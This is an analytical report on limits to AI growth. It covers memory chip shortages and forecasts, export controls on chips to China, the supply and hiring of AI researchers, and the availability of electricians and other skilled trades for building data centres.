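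AI data centres also need ordinary memory for the general-purpose servers that run alongside AI chips. Demand for that memory has grown as AI agents have spread, according to UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* ("AI servers support fourth-quarter memory price rises"). Switching a wafer to HBM may therefore ease a data centre's HBM shortage but worsen its shortage of ordinary memory. The same article forecasts that memory makers will keep moving capacity towards servers and may cut supplies to PC makers in 2027.

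### When relief might come

A new memory plant costs an estimated $15–20 billion, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, and takes at least two years to build and equip. Chey put the wait for additional wafers at four to five years, which presumably includes planning and the gradual increase in output after opening. Micron expects its first new Idaho plant to begin production in 2027. Samsung's next plant at Pyeongtaek and Micron's HBM plant in Hiroshima are due in 2028. Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) reports that most of Micron's latest increase in construction spending is for cleanrooms that will be ready in late 2028 or beyond.

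Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by about three years. *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026) reports the view of Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives TrendForce's dates, and *Micron CEO Expects Memory Shortages to Worsen in 2028* (Thomas) gives Micron's view.

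| Forecaster | Business | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmaintell | Market research | Gap narrows significantly in 2027; possible downturn in 2029 |
| TrendForce | Market research | Prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028; in its "bear case" they start falling in late 2027 |
| Team Group | Sells memory | Supply and demand balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |
| Micron | Makes memory | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026 |
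| SK hynix | Makes memory | Shortage lasts through 2030 |

The companies that expect the longest shortage all sell memory, and a customer who believes them is more likely to sign a five-year contract at today's prices. Jason Chen, who runs the computer maker Acer, has accused memory makers of hyping the shortage to protect their margins, but Acer buys memory and would benefit from lower prices. The research firms have less at stake, though their views can change quickly. Earlier in November, Bank of America had cited a TrendForce analyst to support the idea that memory could avoid a downturn in 2028.

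Some of the disagreement is about what counts as relief. If the 16-gigabit chip fell from $48 to $24, Micron's investors would see a collapse, but a phone maker would still pay almost three times the October 2025 price.

### The case for a glut

Memory has gone from shortage to glut many times. In early 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of stock, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*. Willy Shih, a Harvard professor whom Herbst cites, warns that memory booms have always ended when new factories came into production. He expects that to happen in late 2027 or 2028. A glut can form even while demand is growing, if supply grows faster.

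Demand might weaken because, according to TrendForce, consumer electronics sales are falling, electrical power is limited, and Chinese cloud companies have begun to order less server memory. TrendForce also sees a risk that Nvidia will cut its financial support for the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips. If those companies can't raise money elsewhere, their orders may disappear before the new plants open.

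Investors were already worried in October. SK hynix had just reported record profits, but its shares were at about half their mid-year peak (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). South Korea's central bank estimated that exports could be as much as $100 billion below forecast if large American technology companies cut their infrastructure spending.

Memory makers know this history and are building cautiously. SK hynix plans to build the shells of new plants early, open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* ("SK hynix: DRAM and HBM sold out through 2029"). With the shells already built, the company can expand faster if demand holds up, and if demand slows it will own some empty buildings instead of idle machines. Expansion still depends on getting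 the machines, for which memory makers compete with TSMC.

On this evidence, falling memory prices in 2028 look more likely than an unbroken shortage until 2030. Several large plants should be running by then, and the shortage would last until 2030 only if demand outgrew all of them. AI chips could stay scarce even if memory gets cheaper, because the supply of TSMC's wafers or ASML's machines could still limit production.

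### Who can buy what

A developer can't draw on the whole world's output. Nvidia anticipated the shortage and reserved wafers, packaging and HBM early, while TrendForce reports that Google failed to secure some key components in time. An order for finished chips can't be filled if one component is missing. Carmakers can't easily change memory suppliers because approving a new part takes them a long time.

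China's supply is even more separate. Export restrictions stop Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines, but their purchases of older equipment still provide about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes far fewer of them than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

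CSIS describes the Chinese company CXMT as the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM and a supplier to Huawei. Apple has argued that buying Chinese memory would relieve the shortage in consumer electronics, but US restrictions on CXMT and YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, make that difficult. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron oppose opening the market to them. CXMT could still affect prices elsewhere. News of a more advanced chip design at CXMT made memory shares fall sharply in October, according to UDN's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026) ("SK hynix: memory short until 2030").

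Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the US has restricted this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, where buyers now need a US licence to receive their orders.

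Such rules make chips scarcer for Chinese developers and may leave more for everyone else, but they don't reduce the number of chips that factories can make. TrendForce's bear case, in which memory prices fall soonest, includes stricter export controls because fewer permitted buyers would mean fewer orders for AI servers.

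## Enrolment, migration and hiring records: the supply of AI researchers

Training a researcher takes longer than building a memory plant. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of university computing departments in North America, is one of the fullest records of how many people start and finish that training. In 2025 more people finished doctorates in computer science than ever before, but far fewer started them.

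### Record doctorates and fewer new students

The Computing Research Association (CRA) measures trends using 63 departments that have answered its survey every year since 2020. They awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16.1 per cent more than in 2024, while their intake of new doctoral students fell by 15 per cent. The rounded figures below are calculated from percentage changes in the survey.

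| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New doctoral students | about 1,230 | about 1,700 | 1,446 |
| Doctorates awarded | 897 | 1,164 | 1,351 |
| All doctoral students | 8,059 | about 9,580 | 10,056 |

Both trends can occur at once because a doctorate usually takes at least five years. Most people who graduated in 2025 had started by 2021, well before the recent decline. Someone who started in autumn 2025 will probably finish in 2030 or 2031, and the CRA also expects the decline to appear in degree counts in the early 2030s.

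The CRA suspects that doctorates are already at or near their peak, but the number may hold up for several more years. New students peaked at 1,714 in 2021, and much of that class has probably yet to graduate. The 2024 class was almost as large. Departments' own forecasts also suggest growth. The 86 that gave one expect to award about 23 computing doctorates each next year, compared with about 20 each among the 109 that reported awards for 2025. (Larger departments may be likelier to give a forecast.)

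If one in five of the 1,446 people who started in 2025 leaves without a doctorate, about 1,157 will graduate, almost exactly as many as graduated in 2024. The fall in intake would then undo only one year's growth, but it would matter much more if it continued.

The record total of 10,056 students is harder to accept. New students outnumbered graduates by only 95 in 2025, so the total should have grown by at most about that many, yet the Computing Research Association (CRA) reports a rise of 5 per cent, or nearly 500. Transfers from master's courses or inconsistent reporting may explain the gap. In a wider group of departments that answered the CRA in both 2024 and 2025, the total fell by 2.2 per cent, new doctoral students fell by 12.8 per cent and doctorates rose by 14.4 per cent.

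A lack of applicants doesn't explain the smaller intake. In the 63 departments, applications from abroad rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and applications from US residents rose by 44 per cent to 6,419. There were fewer applicants than applications, because one person may apply to many departments, but departments across the survey accepted only about one application in eight. The number of places is a more likely limit, as it was for the biomedical students whose enrolment followed funding more closely than pay.

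Doctorates are also only one route into AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, covers 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States. Of these, 42 per cent hold a doctorate and 34 per cent have a master's degree as their highest qualification. The departments in the CRA's survey awarded 1,909 computer science doctorates in 2025, equal to less than 1 per cent of that group, so these graduates alone would enlarge it very slowly.

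Changes in master's enrolment could affect the supply sooner. The number of master's students fell by a quarter in one year, from 59,107 to 44,363, in the 122 departments that reported it in both years. A master's degree usually takes one or two years, so most of the effect on the job market will come by 2027. The CRA says likely explanations include fewer new students, the graduation of unusually large earlier classes, and visa problems. More than half of new master's students come from abroad.

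### Moves to the United States

Migration has supplied much of the growth in American AI research. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, count about 7,500 AI researchers in US industry in the decade to 2010 and 18,000 from 2011 to 2021. They attribute about 60 per cent of the increase to people born abroad.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. The data come from the company Zeki, which has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, data collections or new models. Zeki follows their public career histories and records when they change country.

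The percentages may describe net flow (arrivals minus departures) rather than arrivals. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web summary of the same chapter, illustrates the claim with charts of net flow. The US net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. If the percentages refer to net flow, it was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024.

Net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. Suppose 500 people arrive in a country and 264 leave, for a net gain of 236. Later only 250 arrive and 224 leave, for a net gain of 26. Arrivals have halved, but net flow has fallen by 89 per cent.

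The charts show 12-month averages, and the 2025 values are all multiples of one-twelfth, so the values are almost certainly in people per month. If so, the United States gained about 310 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 a year at the peak. Even the peak rate would add less than 2 per cent a year to the 220,520 authors and inventors already there.

The data for recent years are probably incomplete. Stanford HAI explains that people often update their profiles late, and that Zeki keeps them at their last known residence until they do. A researcher who moved from Toronto to San Francisco in late 2025 may therefore still be counted in Canada. Averaging over twelve months smooths the series but doesn't correct for unreported moves. If late updates hide arrivals and departures equally, they could explain the whole fall only if Zeki were missing about four-fifths of moves. That seems too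 many, so the fall is probably real but smaller than 80 per cent.

Zeki's method also leaves out people who have not yet published, including most students who arrive to start a doctorate. This group is important because students from abroad earned at least half of the computer science doctorates in the CRA's 2025 survey, and 93 per cent of new US computing doctoral graduates whose location is known took their first job in the United States.

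A researcher who stays in Bangalore instead of moving to California is a loss to the United States, but is a loss to the world only if they learn less at home than they would have abroad. A frontier developer in California has fewer people to choose from, unless it can employ them in another country. Stanford HAI finds that arrivals and departures are both declining, which suggests that more people are staying where they are. India's net outflow had shrunk sharply by 2025 but, at about 17 people a month, was still the largest of any country covered. Zeki's data exclude people in China, so they are a poor guide to whether the United States is losing researchers to Chinese employers.

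### How fast frontier developers are hiring

Anthropic's growth is the best documented, because the company had to publish figures before selling its shares. The first column below combines figures from the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie*, which draws on the share prospectus, and Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). The second gives estimates by the data company Revelio Labs, reproduced in Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026).

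| Date | Company or press figure | Revelio Labs |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 940 | 1,314 |
| End of 2025 | about 2,300 | 3,013 |
| First quarter of 2026 | | 3,830 |
| End of September 2026 | about 5,300 | |

Revelio's counts are 30 to 40 per cent higher, but both series show Anthropic more than doubling in 2025. Revelio may be including contractors, or people who wrongly list Anthropic as their employer. It counts 170 people in South Asia, with a median salary of $16,000, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's pay levels. Sci-Tech Today also gives annual growth of 13.4 per cent for early 2026 and concludes that hiring is slowing, but its own table shows the workforce growing 2.4-fold over that year.

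From the end of 2024 to September 2026, Anthropic's staff grew about 5.6-fold, or 2.7-fold a year. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company describes this growth as "more than fivefold".

Sources disagree more about OpenAI's headcount. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* relays a Financial Times report from early 2026 that the company had 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Market-research firms had already put its staff at about 7,400 in 2025. The plan amounts to growth of 78 per cent from the Financial Times figure, but 8 per cent from the firms' estimate. The Financial Times cited people with knowledge of the plan, so its figure is probably more accurate.

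There is even less evidence for Google DeepMind, because it is part of a larger company. Scattered media reports and estimates suggest that it had about 6,700 employees in 2025 and that its headcount was growing roughly 1.4-fold a year.

Most job openings at Anthropic and OpenAI are outside research. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted AI companies' job advertisements in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31 and 28 per cent respectively, up sharply from a year earlier. An advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, so shares of openings are only a rough guide to shares of hires. Some engineering jobs also involve work that a broader definition would count as research.

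If these shares apply to headcount, 12 per cent of the about 3,000 people Anthropic added in the first nine months of 2026 is 360 researchers, and 7 per cent of the 3,500 people OpenAI planned to add is 245. Together the two companies would be taking on roughly 600 researchers in a year. The CRA traced 935 of the people who earned computing doctorates in the United States in 2025 to jobs in industry, and has no information on another 578. Hiring 600 a year is therefore a substantial demand on a small group, even though many recruits will be experienced or have no doctorate.

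### What pay shows about scarcity

TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 per employee. About $1.1 billion of that was in shares. The rest, which includes benefits and payroll taxes, comes to around $460,000 per employee at an annual rate.

Personnel costs were 3.5 times as high as a year earlier, and the workforce was about 2.7 times as large, so the cost per employee had risen by roughly 30 per cent. That increase would fit a shortage, but the cost of paying people in shares depends on how investors value the company. Total personnel costs were slightly lower than in the previous quarter. The average also covers everybody from sales staff to senior scientists, so it is weak evidence about researchers.

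Census records give a clearer picture of researchers' pay, though only up to 2021. Akcigit and colleagues find that annual earnings at the top 1 per cent level in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. At universities, they rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The number of researchers in industry also grew quickly. When pay and employment rise together, employers' demand has usually grown faster than the number of people willing to work at the old pay. The biggest pay increases went to the few researchers at the top.

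### New entrants and people who change employer

Many well-known hires at frontier developers come from rivals. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, joined later. Haranas's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI recruiting a prominent researcher from Meta Superintelligence Labs.

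Such lists feature executives and famous scientists, so they can't show what share of all hires come from rivals. Headcount helps a little, because hires between OpenAI and Anthropic don't add to their combined total. Together they were on course to add about 6,500 people in 2026, almost as many as Google DeepMind employed in 2025. Hiring that many from rivals would have left those companies with almost no staff, so most of the recruits must be new to frontier development.

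Many of these hires probably had the skills before they joined. Anthropic's chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, came from the payments company Stripe and had earlier led engineering teams at Microsoft and Amazon. None of the headcount sources separates hires like him from new graduates or physicists who changed fields, who add to the total number of people with the skills.

### Whether hiring drains the universities

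Akcigit and colleagues matched people who had published academic papers to US employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. The share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of those who moved to industry remained there over the next five years.

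To find out how leaving academia changes a researcher's output, the study compared people who moved to industry with people who moved between universities. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so they were more alike than leavers and stayers would be. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 64 per cent fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group, and obtained over six times as many patents. They also earned 63 per cent more. The study found no sign that the groups had followed different trends before they moved.

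With fewer papers, students elsewhere have less new work to learn from. But the study does not measure the number of students, and it defines leaving academia broadly. People enter the data when they publish their first paper, and doctoral students whose main job is at their university count as academics. When one of these students graduates and joins Google, the study counts a researcher leaving academia, although the university has lost a graduate rather than a teacher. Many of the departures among people under 40 are probably students graduating into jobs outside academia.

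The effect on training would have been small by 2021 even if the whole increase from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent had consisted of professors whom universities never replaced. A department with 100 professors would have lost an extra 1.2 a year, or about six over five years, and perhaps 6 per cent of its capacity to train researchers. In the CRA's 63 departments, the number of doctorates awarded rose by half in the five years to 2025.

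More recent figures are less reassuring. In 2025, departments the CRA tracks lost 6.6 per cent of their assistant professors and 5.4 per cent of their full professors. Nine in ten responding departments reported at least one departure. The CRA does not say how many of them went to AI companies, and some will have retired or moved to another university. Departments expect to hire about 11.5 per cent more assistant professors next year, which would offset part of the loss if they can fill the posts.

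The median department awarded 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025. Under the earlier teacher-hiring model, the gain from hiring professors would disappear after a little over six years, assuming that rate and five years of training. Departures that began around 2023 might therefore not reduce the total number of researchers until about 2029.

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024), which Akcigit and colleagues cite, looks more directly at students. It covers AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the professors who left had tenure or taught at top universities. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI. If so, those who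 became researchers may also have been less prepared, but the number of start-ups is only indirect evidence of that.

Professors can also take a company job without giving up teaching. Akcigit and colleagues find that 11.5 per cent of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9 per cent in earlier years. The true share is probably higher, because the records miss most consulting. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that professors disagree about whether such arrangements are still as common. One at New York University said the arrangements had become less common because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

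### Fewer first jobs and the next generation of students

Hiring at the top of the field has coincided with a poor job market for beginners. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford's findings, reports that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent from 2024, while employment of older developers kept growing. Employers must have wanted fewer young developers, whether because of AI or for other reasons, since a surplus of graduates could make jobs harder to get but wouldn't reduce the number of young people in work.

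Meanwhile, universities are producing more computing graduates than ever. Departments that answered the CRA's survey in both years awarded 45,932 bachelor's degrees in 2025, up 11.9 per cent. Many of these students chose computing during the hiring boom of 2021 and graduated into a much weaker market, as the cobweb model predicts.

The model also predicts that students will now turn away from computing, but the evidence is mixed. In the CRA's long-running group of departments, the number of new bachelor's students in computer science fell by 12.9 per cent in 2025. In its wider comparison of 95 departments, the number rose by 1.2 per cent. Master's and doctoral intake fell in both groups. Since so many graduate students come from abroad, visas may explain more of that fall than job prospects do.

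A shortage of entry-level jobs could reduce the supply of researchers a few years from now, because some people learn to build AI systems as junior engineers. Stanford HAI says that heavy reliance on AI tools may also slow how quickly people develop skills. In the short run, though, a weak job market can encourage people to stay at university. That may be one reason doctoral applications rose so much, but the increase will add researchers only if universities have places for the applicants.

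### Training inside companies and recruits from other fields

Companies can train researchers themselves. Michael Parekh's *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers* quotes a press report that Meta sometimes lets students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv work in its FAIR research laboratory while doing a doctorate at a local university. Hugo Touvron and Gautier Izacard, who co-wrote the first paper on Meta's Llama models, studied this way. These students can use far more computing power than most universities could offer, but they still need a university to enrol them and award the degree.

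On-the-job training probably involves far more people, though companies publish little about it. It takes up a lot of experienced employees' time at a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because 2.7-fold growth in a year means 1.7 newcomers for every employee from the year before.

High pay also attracts people who trained for something else. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, was a theoretical physicist and a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Physicists and mathematicians already have much of the training, so they can probably switch far faster than a school-leaver could qualify. The number of AI researchers in US industry more than doubled between the two periods that Akcigit and colleagues compare, as top pay soared. The study doesn't show how many came from other fields or whether pay was the reason, but supply clearly was not fixed. (A physicist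 who switches to AI is, of course, a loss to physics.)

### Graduates with AI training

The number of people with AI training in the United States is still growing. The number of doctorates awarded is at a record high, and the recent, smaller doctoral classes will not graduate until about 2030. The drop in master's students is proportionally larger and will reduce the number of graduates sooner, so it deserves more attention than it gets. Fewer people may move to the United States, but most of those who don't will still work in other countries.

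Scarcity is harder to judge, because the job market differs by level. Only 11 of the 1,515 new US doctoral graduates whose employment status is known were unemployed in 2025, so employers seem able to absorb them. Industry hired 61 per cent of new doctoral graduates in the CRA's long-running group, up from 55 per cent in 2024. Young developers without a doctorate are finding less work. A general shortage of people with computing degrees therefore looks unlikely, although there may well be shortages in particular specialities.

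### People with experience of frontier training runs

Very few people have helped train one of the most capable models, and universities cannot easily teach how to do it. Stanford HAI counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and only one from academia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training data size and training time for several of their largest models. Newcomers therefore have to learn much of the work at the companies that do it.

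Nobody counts the researchers with experience at frontier AI companies, but Anthropic's headcount gives a rough idea of how quickly their number can grow. The company had 5,300 employees in September 2026 after growing about 170 per cent in a year, which implies it had roughly 1,960 in September 2025. If almost nobody left, about 1,960 employees had at least a year's experience there by September 2026. The equivalent number a year earlier was below 940, because Anthropic had fewer than 940 employees in September 2024. The experienced group therefore more than doubled in a year, though only a minority of its members do research.

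A year's experience at a frontier developer takes much less time to gain than a doctorate, so the supply of experienced people can respond faster than the supply of graduates, but it still lags behind hiring. At most 18 per cent of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had been there at the end of 2024, and newcomers may struggle to get enough time with these longer-serving colleagues. People who have led several large training runs take even longer to replace, and a rival can hire them away in a week. Even as their number grows, they are probably the scarcest researchers, which would fit the very high pay at the top.

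The supply of AI researchers would shrink if enough of them stopped working. TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026) ("Almost all Anthropic employees are now millionaires") quotes the head of Hill, a platform that tracks private company shares, as saying that few people seem to have left Anthropic so far because they expect to gain from their shares. That reason to stay may now weaken. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Hill estimates that about 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings straight away. Those who use the money to start AI companies will still be part of the world's supply, unlike those who retire early.

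## Job counts and employer surveys: electricians, technicians and cluster engineers

Electricians take almost as long to train as AI researchers with doctorates, but there are far more electricians. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a typical apprenticeship of four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid on-the-job training each year. Electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers build data centres and chip plants, and technicians then keep the buildings and equipment running. Cluster engineers make thousands of chips work together as one machine and find the fault when a training run stops.

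Technicians can start sooner. CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers* describes data centre technicians who install, monitor and repair servers in shifts around the clock. Some employers hire them straight from school, so a beginner can probably do simple jobs within months, though anyone in charge of power or cooling needs years of experience. A cluster engineer typically needs a computing degree or similar skills, and then several years of work on large systems.

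### Temporary and permanent work

Demand for builders depends on how much capacity companies add each year, while demand for technicians depends on how much they already run. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that a data centre takes about five person-years of skilled labour per megawatt to build, so a 100-megawatt site might employ 250 people for two years. Running the finished site takes far fewer people.

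Suppose a region starts one such data centre every year, and each employs 50 technicians once it opens. From the second year on, the region has 500 builders at work, but the number of technicians grows by 50 a year. If companies then start no more sites, all 500 builders need other work within two years, while the technicians keep their jobs.

Forecasts that add up temporary jobs can be very large. CBS News reports that the American Edge Project, an advocacy group formed by Meta, expects US data centres to create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and about 697,000 permanent ones. The whole US construction industry had 8.33 million jobs in January 2026, according to Construction Citizen's *AGC's Data DIGest* (2026). The forecast presumably counts a worker again at each new site.

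### Official counts

Electricians held 821,000 jobs in the United States in 2025. Laezman (2019) reports that they held 666,900 in 2016, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 726,500 for 2026. The trade has therefore grown by 23 per cent and passed the projection a year early. (Official statistics count apprentices as members of the trade they are learning, so not all 821,000 are fully qualified.)

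The number of electricians rose by 154,000 between 2016 and 2025. IBEW Local 3, a branch of the electricians' union in New York, repeats a common claim that about 10,000 electricians retire or change careers each year and only 7,000 join, but at that rate the number would have fallen by 27,000 over the same period.

Construction as a whole has grown much less. The industry lost 4,000 jobs in 2025 and added 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employment at electrical contractors rose by 1.4 per cent in 2025 to 1.119 million, according to YCharts' *US Construction, Electrical Contractors Employees* (2026), but that total includes office staff and other workers who are not electricians.

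Contractor's *Construction Unemployment Falls to 3.2%, Putting Pressure on Wages* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of construction's job growth in the year to November 2026 came from specialist firms working on non-residential buildings, which include data centres. Home building lost jobs over the same period, so some workers probably moved from building houses to building data centres.

### Openings and vacancies

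*Data Center Hiring Trends 2026*, by the staffing firm The Planet Group, cites "about 81,000 openings annually" for electricians as a sign of the trade's importance to data centre hiring. CSIS quotes the same number, which comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034. The newer projection, for 2025 to 2035, is 72,700 openings a year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions* explains that projected openings combine growth in an occupation with the need to replace people who leave it, so they are not a count of unfilled jobs. The bureau expects the number of electricians to grow by 75,900 over the decade, or about 7,600 a year. The other 65,000 or so openings a year replace people who retire, leave the labour force or change occupation, so about 8 per cent of electricians leave the occupation each year. Both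 sets of projections show growth of 9 per cent over the decade, so the fall in annual openings from 81,000 to 72,700 must come mainly from a lower estimate of how many people will leave.

The bureau also defines leaving an occupation narrowly. An electrician who moves to another electrical firm does not count as leaving, and neither does one who becomes a plumber, because the bureau puts both jobs in the same broad group of construction trades.

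Openings measure demand for new workers, and a year with 72,700 openings could end with every post filled. The bureau does not project the supply of workers, so its projections cannot forecast a shortage. Yet Introl's *340,000 Empty Desks*, a blog post from a company that sells data centre services, says the bureau projects 340,000 unfilled data centre jobs by the end of 2026.

### The builders' association's 349,000

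Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association, said in January 2026 that the construction industry needed 349,000 "net new workers" that year. Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026) explains that ABC's model adds about 3,450 jobs for each extra $1 billion of construction spending and also accounts for current vacancies, unemployment and expected retirements.

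Most of the 349,000 would replace people who retire, according to ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu. "Net new" therefore seems to mean newcomers to the industry, not an increase in its size. Fortune (2026) makes the need look larger than it is by comparing the 349,000 with the 181,000 jobs that the whole US economy added in 2025, a net increase that doesn't count replacements.

ABC's earlier estimates are hard to test for the same reason. *Construction Needs 349K New Workers in 2026* (2026), published by the construction training organisation NCCER, reports that ABC's model put the need for new workers in 2025 at 439,000. Construction employment fell slightly that year. If the industry had really fallen hundreds of thousands of workers short, the next year's estimate should have risen to include the backlog, but it fell by 90,000. ABC attributes the drop to weak forecasts for construction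 spending, which can explain a smaller need but also shows that such estimates depend heavily on those forecasts.

The spending ratio may not apply to data centres either. The Straits Times reports that data centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier. At 3,450 jobs per $1 billion, an extra $50 billion would create about 172,000 jobs, almost twice as many as the whole industry added in the year to November. Workers who moved from other projects could account for some of the difference. Data centres may also need fewer builders per dollar because so much of the money goes to electrical and cooling equipment.

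### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that the company's five-year plans would require about 20 per cent of the existing workforce in skilled trades, such as specialised electricians and mechanics (Lehane, 2025). The estimate came from an analysis OpenAI commissioned. The letter also asked the federal government to help pay for training, so OpenAI had a reason to present the need as large.

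OpenAI has also made a broader claim, writing that the country will need 20 per cent of its current skilled trades workforce for new data centres and energy infrastructure. GBCA, a builders' association in Philadelphia, turned this into a need for 20 per cent more skilled tradespeople. In a town with 100 electricians, OpenAI's version means that 20 of them would work on these projects, while GBCA's means that the town has to find another 20.

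CSIS's labour estimates suggest a much smaller share. It estimates that a data centre takes five person-years of work per megawatt and a power plant takes six. Building 10 gigawatts of each, which matches OpenAI's announced target for data centres, would take 110,000 person-years, or 22,000 workers for five years. Even if all of them were electricians, they would be less than 3 per cent of the country's electricians.

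Chmura, an economics consultancy, cites a study that puts peak construction employment at 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt, with construction lasting 18 to 36 months. If the peak lasted for the whole project, that would be one to six person-years per megawatt, so CSIS's figure of five is already near the top of the range. OpenAI's 20 per cent looks far too high for all skilled trades, though it could still be right if it refers to a small group of specialists or to plans much larger than 10 gigawatts.

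### Pay, vacancies and delays

Employers can exaggerate a shortage more easily than they can exaggerate pay. Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* reports that hourly earnings in construction rose by 4.7 per cent in the year to October 2026, compared with 3.1 per cent across all industries. Construction unemployment fell to 3.2 per cent in November, the lowest November rate since at least the turn of the century.

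Vacancies have also grown. Construction employers were recruiting for 259,000 unfilled posts in October, 63,000 more than a year earlier, according to Contractor's *Construction Job Openings Fall to 259,000 in October*. Rising pay and vacancies fit the lasting kind of shortage that Arrow and Capron described. The shortage looks moderate, though, because construction pay is growing only 1.6 percentage points faster than pay elsewhere, and vacancies fell by 51,000 in October alone.

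Building costs suggest greater strain near data centres. Oxford Economics finds that they rose by more than 7 per cent in a year in places such as Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas, compared with a national average of 3.9 per cent. These costs presumably include materials, so labour explains only part of the difference.

Delays are more direct evidence that a shortage matters. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis*, 42 per cent of construction firms said that shortages of workers, either their own or their subcontractors', had delayed projects, down from 45 per cent in 2025. This was the most common cause of delay, ahead of shortages of electrical equipment at 29 per cent. The survey covers all kinds of construction, and only 28 per cent of the firms had worked on a data centre in the previous year.

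Electricians were the hardest workers to find, with 81 per cent of firms that had openings for them reporting difficulty filling them. The association also emphasises that 88 per cent of firms with vacancies in the manual trades found them "as hard or harder" to fill than a year earlier, but only 50 per cent found them harder. More firms cut their workforce by at least 5 per cent than expanded it by that much. The association lobbies for training money and for legal ways to hire foreign workers, so its choice of headline numbers deserves some caution.

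Workers have nevertheless moved into data centre construction in large numbers. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres were 319,000 above trend, up from 212,000 in June. Goldman measures these jobs against construction in general, so a fall in house building could raise the estimate even if no data centre hired anyone. The 319,000 figure is more than twice the 140,000 extra skilled workers that CSIS thought the United States might need by 2030 in its highest scenario. The two figures cover different jobs, but the comparison suggests that employers can find builders faster than a four-year apprenticeship would imply, partly by taking them from other work.

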